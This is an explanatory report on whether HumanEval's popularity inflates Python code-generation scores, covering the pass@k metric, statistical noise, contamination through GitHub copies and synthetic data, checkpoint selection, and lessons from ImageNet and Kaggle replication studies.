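# Does HumanEval's popularity inflate Python code-generation scores?

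## What HumanEval measures and how a score could be too high

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems. OpenAI released it in July 2021 to measure how well a language model can turn a written description into working code. It soon became a standard benchmark, a fixed public test that developers use to compare their models. In April 2023 it was the most downloaded code-generation dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, according to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

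HumanEval's popularity is also the reason to suspect that its scores are too high. The problems and their answers have been on the open web for more than five years, and developers train models on text from there. A model might score well partly because its training data included the problems, or because its developers tuned it for similar exercises. Since the problems are in Python, this could also make models look better or more consistent in Python than in other languages.

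### A problem and its tests

Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because they were worried that their model's training data would include solutions to existing problems. The model, Codex, was a GPT language model trained further on Python files from GitHub, a code-hosting site with many such solutions. They point to more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that had supplied part of an earlier benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is new. Some of the 164 are standard beginner exercises, such as adding two numbers or finding the length of a string.

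Each problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a description in English, usually with examples), a reference solution and a handful of unit tests, 7.7 on average. The model gets the signature and the docstring and has to write the rest. Here is one of the easy ones, with one of its two examples left out:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
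    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

One line is enough to pass:

```python
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

Codex solved this problem in about 90% of its attempts. A much harder problem supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and requires the function that unscrambles it. Codex solved that one about once in 200 attempts.

A unit test runs the function on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) shows how strict this is with problem 136, where the function must return the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, or `None` where there isn't one. Codex's answer works on any list that contains both negative and positive integers. If either kind is missing, it tries to take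 the maximum or minimum of `None` and crashes, so the whole answer counts as incorrect.

Chen and colleagues chose tests over a comparison with the reference text because very different programs can do the same job. They also found that right and wrong answers often had similar textual overlap with the reference solution. Running the code can cause small scoring problems too. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes several models whose code was functionally correct but contained stray characters that Python rejects. The evaluators removed these characters before running the tests, and the models would have scored lower if they hadn't.

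### From tests to a score

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem (they used 200), counting the c correct ones, and computing for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over the 164 problems.

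If a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct, the fraction for k = 1 is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, which equals c/n. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 from the 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83 here, is biased.

A model's pass@1 score can vary considerably depending on how its answers are generated. Some evaluators average over many random samples. Others take one deterministic answer per problem, always choosing the model's most probable next piece of text (greedy decoding), as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does. Liu and colleagues tested WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, both ways and got 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with random sampling. The decoding method alone changed the score by nearly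 twelve points, so comparisons between published scores are less reliable the more their set-ups differ.

In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt. GPT-3, its general-purpose predecessor, solved none, and GPT-J, an open model of the same period, solved 11.4%. A later Codex reached 45.9% when Cassano and colleagues tested it in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 88.4% in tests by Liu and colleagues in 2023. In 2025 *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* reported 96.2% for OpenAI's o1-mini. *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review, puts frontier models at or above 95% and attributes most of the remaining failures to faults in the dataset. At that level HumanEval no longer separates the best models, and *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes this. Researchers still use HumanEval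 for smaller models and for experiments on prompting.

### How coarse a 164-problem test is

One problem is worth 1/164 of the score, or 0.6 points. A two-point lead is three or four problems.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of questions that its makers could equally well have written. The score then estimates the model's success rate on the whole pool, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n) for a score p on n questions. For a score of 90% on HumanEval's 164 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/164), or about 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.6 points. For a score of 50%, the interval is plus or minus 7.7 points.

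Even these intervals slightly understate the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known success rates and found that with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For a score of 90% on 164 problems, it runs from about 84.5% to 93.7%, extending further below the score than above it.

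Researchers can compare two models more precisely with less work than writing more problems would take. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise, one from a model answering the same question differently each time and the other from the choice of these 164 questions. If two models score around 50%, their total scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

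Most of that advantage disappears when testing for inflation, because the natural comparison is between one model's scores on HumanEval and on a different set of problems, which can't be matched question by question. If a model scores 90% on HumanEval and someone writes 164 new problems of exactly the same difficulty, its two scores could differ by up to about 6.5 points by chance. Averaging many attempts reduces only part of this variation, and adding more models gives limited help because similar models tend to fail on the same questions.

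### Contamination, familiarity and inflation

The complaint that a model "has seen the test" can mean three different things. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close copies in the model's training data. *Familiarity* is any advantage the model gets from exposure to the problems or from tuning for this kind of problem. *Inflation* is the gap between the model's score and the score it would get on equally hard, unseen problems.

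Contamination means that test problems were in the training data, which someone with access to the data can check. Inflation is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without seeing those problems, so nobody can determine it from the training data or the score. Suppose a model solves 148 of the 164 problems, a score of 90.2%, and that 60 of the 164 were in its training data. It solves 58 of those 60. If it would have solved 52 of 60 equally hard problems that it had never seen, the inflation is six problems, or 3.7 points, even though more than a third of the test was contaminated. If it would have solved 58 of the unfamiliar problems too, the inflation is zero, which is possible because a strong model can solve a problem like `incr_list` without remembering the answer.

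HumanEval can also influence a model without any of its problems being in the training data, as when a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best HumanEval score. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a statistical test for detecting inflated scores, makes this objection to definitions of contamination based only on training data. It instead defines "contamination" as artificially high benchmark performance that does not carry over to the real task, whatever the cause. That is close to what inflation means here, and a paper that reports "contamination" in this sense has measured something quite different from one that reports copies of the problems in a dataset.

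Measuring inflation requires new problems that are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure. If the new problems are a little harder, every model's score drops, and even models with accurate scores look inflated. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, addressed this problem for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. They wrote new questions modelled on one category of the old ones, then looked for differences between the two sets. Models from before TruthfulQA's release, which could not have been trained on either set, scored about the same on both. Neither people nor a classifier trained for the purpose could pick out the new questions at better than chance. Of twenty newer models tested on both sets, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public one.

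They also compared three of these gaps with an earlier measurement of how often the same models could reproduce a hidden answer option from TruthfulQA word for word. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap (13.1 points) and the lowest rate of exact reproduction (10%), while Mistral 7B had the smallest gap (8.5 points) and the highest rate (15%). Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results are a reason to be cautious about treating signs of memorisation as a measure of inflation.

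Repeating the exercise for HumanEval would be awkward because the check on difficulty needs models that predate the benchmark, and those models were weak. In 2021, even the best model that Chen and colleagues tested, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, solved only 37.7% of the problems on a single attempt. Testing models of that strength could show that the easier problems in two sets are equally hard, but it would show almost nothing about the harder problems, which are the ones that separate a model scoring 90% today from one scoring 80%.

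### Weak tests are a separate problem

Even without exposure, a HumanEval score can be too high because the unit tests accept some wrong programs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the program must return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's answer sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve their order. The answer passes because its output is still correct for the inputs in the original tests.

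Liu and colleagues' remedy, EvalPlus, generates more tests. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and prompts it for about 30 new inputs that might cause errors. A program then generates up to a thousand variations on these by, for example, changing numbers, deleting list items or repeating parts of strings. Each candidate answer runs on all the inputs, and its outputs must match those of a correct reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but an average of 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by their count.

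The reference solutions needed repair first, because Liu and colleagues found that 18 of them (11%) were faulty. The solution to problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets and so rejects 31 December 1999, an error that none of the original tests caught.

With greedy decoding, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
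| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 | 4.8 |

Liu and colleagues stress that the ranking also changes, with two CodeLlama models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtaking ChatGPT on HumanEval+. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence for the drops in score. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two problems and Phind's is six, and with one attempt per problem, either lead could be due to chance.

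These drops don't measure inflation, because the stricter tests catch wrong answers whether or not the model has seen the problem. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems, so it doesn't remove the advantage of having seen them, and a model that had memorised a correct solution would pass both versions. A model that had memorised one of the 18 faulty reference solutions could pass the original tests and fail the new ones, so a little of the drop might come from memory, but we can't tell how much from the totals.

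The causes of a lower score are even harder to separate on HumanEvalNext. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025), which introduced this revision, reports that the average pass@1 of ten open code models fell by 31.2% relative to the original. But the revision has harder problems as well as stricter tests, as Caballar and Stryker (2026) note in *What is HumanEval?*, so even a model unfamiliar with the original problems would probably score lower.

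### The same problems in other languages

To compare Python with other languages, researchers needed the same problems in those languages, and two teams produced them in different ways.

*CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced a code model of the same name and HumanEval-X, which extends HumanEval to C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. The prompt, reference solution and tests of all 164 problems were rewritten by hand in each language, which with the Python originals makes 820 problem-solution pairs. The rewritten versions follow each language's naming conventions, and their tests are adjusted where languages behave differently. For example, Python rounds a half to the nearest even number and the other languages do not, so the expected results had to change.

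In MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues automated the translation by writing 18 small compilers, one per language. Each compiler translates the function signature, tests, examples and any type annotations. The compilers don't translate solutions, because the model has to write those, so most need only a couple of hundred lines of code or fewer. Another tool replaces Python terms in the problem description, so that "list" becomes "array" or "vector", and "True" becomes 1 in Perl. Cassano and colleagues left out three HumanEval problems because the method cannot handle their helper functions, and up to five more fail in some languages with strict types. They also translated MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of 974 short exercises that developers often report alongside HumanEval.

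Both methods change a problem's text and keep its logic. A search for exact copies of the Python version would miss a Java translation, but a model that had learned the Python solution might still be able to apply the same logic in Java. A translated problem therefore does not count as unseen under the definition of inflation, even if its text is entirely new to the model.

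## The case that popularity inflates the scores

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) argue that HumanEval's popularity has led people to copy its problems across the web, write training exercises that resemble them and use the score to decide which version of a model to release. They work at Cohere, which trains its own language models. By their account, every major announcement of a model with strong coding skills in 2023 and 2024 gave a score on HumanEval, MBPP or both, and a developer who left them out could hardly present a model as competitive. A high score brings scientific credit and money, and public copies of the problems make it easier to get one.

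Papers were still reporting HumanEval scores in 2026. In May, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* used HumanEval as its coding test and ranked EngGPT2 first among the Italian models on it. In October, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, a paper on training models with feedback on their intermediate steps, reported HumanEval pass@1.

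Matton and colleagues use "contamination" for any procedure that makes the test no longer unseen. This includes choosing a model by its test score, which counts as familiarity in this report.

### Copies on the open web

A new programming problem with a good solution can cost dozens of dollars, so developers collect much of their training data from sites such as GitHub. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for HumanEval's 164 prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own projects. A developer who trains a model on GitHub code without filtering it will very probably include HumanEval problems in the training data.

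HumanEval problems can also enter a model's training data through its users. When outsiders test a commercial model on HumanEval, they send the problems to the company that runs it. If the company later samples user requests, pays people to write good answers and trains on the result, the sample may include some of those problems. They may also be reworded or reformatted, which makes them harder to filter out.

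Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial model HumanEval prompts that broke off partway through the description, to show that it had memorized the problems. They write that the output exactly matched the reference solution, but in their printed examples, the model restores the missing description rather than writing the code. One prompt includes the function's name, `is_happy`, but ends before the description gets to what the function should check about a string. The model completed the sentence and added HumanEval's own definition of a happy string (at least three letters, with any three in a row all different), which it is very unlikely to have guessed.

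The other examples are weaker. In one, the model left out the condition that only vowels in even positions count, even though the prompt named HumanEval as the source of the problem. The experiment is good evidence that the model had seen at least one of the problems before, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score.

### Synthetic exercises that resemble the test

Developers also train code models on large amounts of synthetic data. They typically collect programming prompts, generate answers with an existing language model, and keep the answers that pass model-written tests. Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset with about 110,000 prompts.

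Its name comes from a method that *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted for code. The method gives a language model an existing exercise and an instruction to make it slightly harder, for example by adding a constraint of about ten words or replacing a common requirement with a rarer one. If the starting exercises include a HumanEval problem, the method will produce variants of it with new wording.

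Matton and colleagues looked up the closest evol-instruct prompt for each problem in a random sample from HumanEval, and the three pairs they print are all plainly related. In one, HumanEval asks for a function `x_or_y(n, x, y)` that returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. It gives two examples, `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`, which equals 34, and `x_or_y(15, 8, 5)`, which equals 5. The evol-instruct prompt asks for the same function in C++, with a heavily reworded description and the same two examples. Another prompt adds a parameter to a HumanEval problem about piling up stones.

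They consider two explanations for this resemblance. The number of short, self-contained programming exercises is limited, so a very large synthetic set might cover most of them without copying any. Alternatively, the test problems might have got into the process that generated the data. For `x_or_y` the first explanation isn't credible, because two people wouldn't independently choose arbitrary numbers like 34 and 12.

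They then added evol-instruct to the data used to fine-tune (further train) Cohere's Command R Refresh model. Its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2. Its score didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 new Python problems that they paid people with competitive programming experience to write. We would expect this pattern if the data mostly helped with problems that resemble HumanEval.

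The comparison between HumanEval and LBPP is less conclusive than it looks. LBPP is harder, so data that improved the model only on easy problems would also leave its LBPP score unchanged. Each test also has only about 160 problems, so chance can produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two models. The argument depends on the difference between a 9-point rise on HumanEval and no rise on LBPP. Because both figures are this noisy, that difference would need to exceed about 11 points (8 × √2) to rule out chance.

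Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, ran the experiment in the other direction. They noticed that models trained on different datasets varied widely on HumanEval and hardly at all on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems from programming contests. For each HumanEval problem, they found the training example that shared the largest fraction of its short word sequences. They removed the overlapping examples from three datasets and trained the same model, Llama 3 8B, on the versions before and after cleaning:

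| Training set | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

The Code-Feedback result fits the argument well. After cleaning removed 3.4% of the dataset's examples, the model solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems but did slightly better on LiveCodeBench. For the other two datasets, both scores fell by similar amounts, as they would if the cleaning had removed useful training data. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct overlapped most with HumanEval, yet its HumanEval score fell by only 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some of the copies, which is plausible but makes the result hard to count for or against the argument. Chance could explain a drop of 8 points, slightly more than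 even the 7.3-point drop for Code-Feedback.

There is more agreement that the copies exist. *WaveCoder* (2023) compared HumanEval's reference solutions with the code in three training sets, using numerical representations of meaning instead of exact text. It reports serious leakage between HumanEval and a Magicoder version of evol-instruct. But evol-instruct doesn't always produce such leakage. In a later version of their paper, Luo and colleagues retrieved the closest training example for each HumanEval problem from their own evolved data and asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair. The ratings were fairly low and did not rise as the exercises evolved. The amount of leakage probably depends on which exercises the developer starts with.

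### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose one to release. Matton and colleagues argue that choosing by HumanEval score is like p-hacking, which means running many analyses and publishing the one that gives a significant result. The chosen checkpoint's published HumanEval score is then too high, partly because of luck.

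Suppose a developer has five equally good checkpoints. Each one always solves 50 of the 164 problems, never solves another 50, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 64. On average it solves 50 + 32 = 82 problems, a score of 50%. The standard deviation is √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4 problems, so the five checkpoints might solve 77, 85, 81, 87 and 80. The developer releases the one that solved 87 and reports 53.0%, three points too high. On average, the best of two such checkpoints scores 1.4 points too high, the best of five 2.8, and the best of twenty 4.6.

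If this luck comes from random sampling, repeating the test would tend to bring the score back towards 50%, and averaging many attempts per problem would remove most of the error. With greedy decoding, repeating the test would give the same answers and the same score. The luck then comes from which borderline problems each checkpoint happens to get right, and testing the checkpoint on new problems would expose it.

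The first version of *WizardCoder* openly describes this kind of selection. After each round of making the exercises harder, Luo and colleagues trained the model and measured its pass@1 on HumanEval. They stopped when the score fell and kept the highest-scoring model, which came from the third round. The later version of the paper uses a separate set of MBPP exercises to decide when to stop. The third round scored highest on both that set and HumanEval, so the fairer rule would have led to the same choice.

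The later version also shows roughly how much scores vary between similar models. Luo and colleagues trained four models, each on about 19,000 examples from different rounds. The models solved 92, 87, 89 and 84 HumanEval problems. If the four were really equally good, reporting only the best would overstate the score by about 2.4 percentage points.

Luck can therefore explain a lead of a few points, but not a rise from 30% to 60%. Selection can also favour a model that really is better at short Python functions but no better at other programming. Matton and colleagues argue that a development set, a test used to make choices during training, is useful only if it resembles what users do, and that HumanEval covers one narrow type of problem. They are responding to the defence that HumanEval now serves as a development set, while the real test is whether users like the model.

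### Practice on the kind of task

A model can also improve on HumanEval by training on similar tasks, without seeing any of its problems. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and they don't consider it malpractice. Their examples include adding question-and-answer data to a model's initial training and, for Gemma and Llama 3, choosing the mix of training data by testing many mixes on benchmarks.

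They measured its effect with 56 base models, meaning models without later tuning to follow instructions. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Since models with more computation behind them usually score higher, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation that went into training it, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

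Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

Two further experiments support this reading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice data only to a group of older models, which gained a similar advantage over the models without it. The advantage disappeared when both groups received the same data.

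They also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, where a model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the prompt listed the answers as multiple-choice options. Memorising the questions should have helped them in both formats, so they had probably become better at multiple choice.

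*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found something similar in mathematics. Fine-tuned versions of a model scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but this lead nearly disappeared once every version had practised on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. One model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model kept a consistent lead, so some fine-tuning gains do go beyond familiarity with the task.

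Neither experiment tested code. The closest case for HumanEval is phi-1, a small Microsoft model. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first trained it on filtered code and synthetic textbooks, and it solved 29% of HumanEval. They then fine-tuned it for seven hours on synthetic exercises in HumanEval's format, completing a Python function from its docstring, and its score rose to 50.6%. When they removed more than 40% of the exercises for being too similar to HumanEval problems and retrained it, it still beat StarCoder, a model more than ten times its size. They also report that the exercises improved the model at tasks the exercises didn't cover, so the gain wasn't just familiarity with the format.

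Practice of this kind may not cause inflation. It would also help phi-1 on 164 new problems of the same type and difficulty, and phi-1 might score the same on both sets. Its HumanEval score would then be accurate for short Python functions, and would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of general programming ability.

### Intent and text searches

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. Copies from GitHub and users' requests, or reworded test problems in someone else's synthetic dataset, can enter the training data without the developer knowing. Developers choose checkpoints and add practice exercises deliberately, but they may do so just to build a better model. Matton and colleagues point out that training on the test has the same effect on the score whether or not anyone intended it.

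Searching the training data for the test's text finds only some of the contamination. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), a family of open code models, the developers removed all training data that shared any run of ten words with HumanEval or several other benchmarks. This kind of filter catches exact copies of a problem but misses a reworded one if no run of ten words survives, and renaming the variables can be enough to hide a copied solution. Looser matching can wrongly flag a different task as a copy, because a small change in wording can change what the task asks for. Matton and colleagues give the example of two instructions that differ by one word, one to check whether a string is a "float" (a decimal number) and the other to check whether it is a "verb".

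Searching the training data for test problems could not reveal selection by score, which adds nothing to that data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents taking shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes this from data leaks because the information reaches the model through repeated use of the same test. A search would also miss training on newly written exercises, since they contain no test problems. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the training data had no overlap with HumanEval, even if selection and training on such exercises had both raised the model's score.

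## The case that the scores remain informative

HumanEval scores can be several points too high and still be useful, for example if they rank models correctly. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from older tests that researchers had reused heavily for years before anyone measured the effect.

### Test reuse before language models

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images. Researchers competed for about a decade to classify them accurately, tuning their models against the same public test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had inflated the scores. Recht's team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and paid online workers to confirm the labels. They ran a decade's worth of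 models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
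| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, gains on the old tests should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones.

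Recht and colleagues therefore think the accuracy fell mainly because the new images were harder. They recorded how often workers picked each image as a match for its label. When they chose new images with rates similar to those in the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they used only the images that workers picked most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Both sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels.

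*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) largely explained why the new images were still harder than old ones with matching rates. With only about ten workers per image, the rates were noisy. The Flickr pool contained many ambiguous photographs, so a high rate there was often due to chance. ImageNet's own images had already been filtered, so their high rates were more often accurate. With 40 workers per image, the average rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

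New problems written to check HumanEval for inflation could turn out harder by the same kind of accident.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided this difficulty by using data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end, so tuning to the public scores should push them above the private ones.

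Roelofs and colleagues surveyed 120 competitions and focused on 34 scored by accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private accuracy was about two points or less, and public scores were not generally higher. One of the five had not split its data randomly, and the others had very small test sets or data from very few people. The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one point, even though some competitions received tens of thousands of submissions.

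Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing a test might do so little harm. Researchers may learn too little from each score to exploit the test, or the models they can realistically train may be so similar that choosing between them gains little. Their experiments don't support one explanation over the other.

### How far this applies to HumanEval

This evidence is relevant to developers who choose models by HumanEval score, but it doesn't cover copies of the test in the training data. The image classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images, and Kaggle competitors never received the answers to the test questions. But a language model trained on GitHub can learn HumanEval's answers directly.

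The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends the record of older benchmarks but argues that newer ones face a serious threat because evaluators no longer know what a language model saw in training. A worse model may therefore outscore a better one because it was better prepared for the test.

HumanEval, with 164 problems, is also much smaller than these tests, and its size is closer to that of Kaggle's outliers than to that of its typical competitions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. In the earlier example of five equally good checkpoints, reporting the best HumanEval score overstated the result by 2.8 points on average. With 10,000 problems and the same mix of difficulty, the overstatement would be about 0.4 points.

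The 2019 results make it less likely that selection alone adds tens of points to a score, but they don't measure how much contamination adds.

### Levels and rankings

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that years of tuning might have raised every model's old score by about the same amount, and that their experiment couldn't have detected this. Such inflation would have left the models' order unchanged. Many people use HumanEval to compare models, and it could still rank them correctly if all its scores were inflated by a similar amount.

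We can write a model's score as

score = ability + inflation

where ability is the score it would get on equally hard problems that it had never met. Here are three invented models, with an average inflation of six points in both cases:

| Model | Ability | Score with equal inflation | Score with unequal inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 + 6 = 86 | 80 + 1 = 81 |
| B | 77 | 77 + 6 = 83 | 77 + 6 = 83 |
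| C | 74 | 74 + 6 = 80 | 74 + 11 = 85 |

The models stay in the right order if every score is inflated by the same amount. A weaker model outranks a stronger one whenever its extra inflation is larger than the stronger model's lead in ability, as in the last column, where unequal inflation completely reverses the order.

Equal exposure wouldn't inflate every model's score by exactly the same amount, because a model can only gain on problems it would otherwise have failed. If three models would score 80, 77 and 74 without exposure, and exposure let each solve half of the problems it would have failed, they would score 90, 88.5 and 87. Their order would stay the same, but each three-point lead would shrink to 1.5 points, or about two and a half HumanEval problems, so chance could more easily reverse it.

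The older image tests support the use of rankings. The Max Planck essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. The main ImageNet-era models, when trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The essay concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, since accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

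Rankings of language models are less dependable. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and used Kendall's τ to measure how well each pair of rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, ignoring ties. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on practice data for each benchmark and tested again. The average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, so unequal preparation probably caused much of the original disagreement.

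None of the 24 benchmarks tested code, but similar results elsewhere are a further reason to expect unequal inflation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some model families looked much better than others until all of them had been trained on the same data. Wang and Heckel found that models ranked very differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, before such training and much more similarly after it. Some code models do change rank between HumanEval and LBPP.

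A HumanEval ranking is more trustworthy when the models learned from the same data. For example, ByteDance's code model Stable-DiffCoder reuses the data and architecture of the company's earlier Seed-Coder. The main change is that it learns by filling in masked blocks of code, while Seed-Coder learns by predicting one piece of text after another. Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-DiffCoder* that the new model does better overall on a broad set of code benchmarks. If Seed-Coder's data contained test problems, both models could have learned from them, so contamination is a less likely explanation for the difference than it would be for models from two companies.

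It is possible, because the new method goes over the same example many times with different parts masked. Fan and colleagues think this helps the model learn more from rare examples, which would include a leaked test problem.

The same reasoning applies when a developer compares a model with a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It gives much less support to the EngGPT2 evaluation's ranking of Italian models, because the developers of those models used different training data.

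### A small space of tasks

A defender of HumanEval can also question whether overlap with training data is a fault. Short programming exercises like those used in job interviews tend to repeat the same tasks, such as testing whether a number is prime or removing duplicates from a list, so two people who each write a few hundred exercises will probably both include some of these.

The amount of overlap expected by coincidence depends on how many possible tasks there are. Suppose that every exercise, in HumanEval or elsewhere, is drawn at random from the same 50,000 tasks. A training set of 110,000 exercises, about the size of evol-instruct, would miss any particular task with probability (1 − 1/50,000)^110,000, or about 11%, so it would contain about 89% of HumanEval's tasks. With five million possible tasks, it would contain only about 2%.

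If the space of everyday exercises is small, the model will also have practised most tasks in any new set of them, so HumanEval's scores may be quite accurate for this kind of work. Programmers also rely on solutions they already know, and one who remembers how to test for a prime number is better than one who has to work it out every time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise accept practice on the kind of task a test contains, though they correct for it when comparing models.

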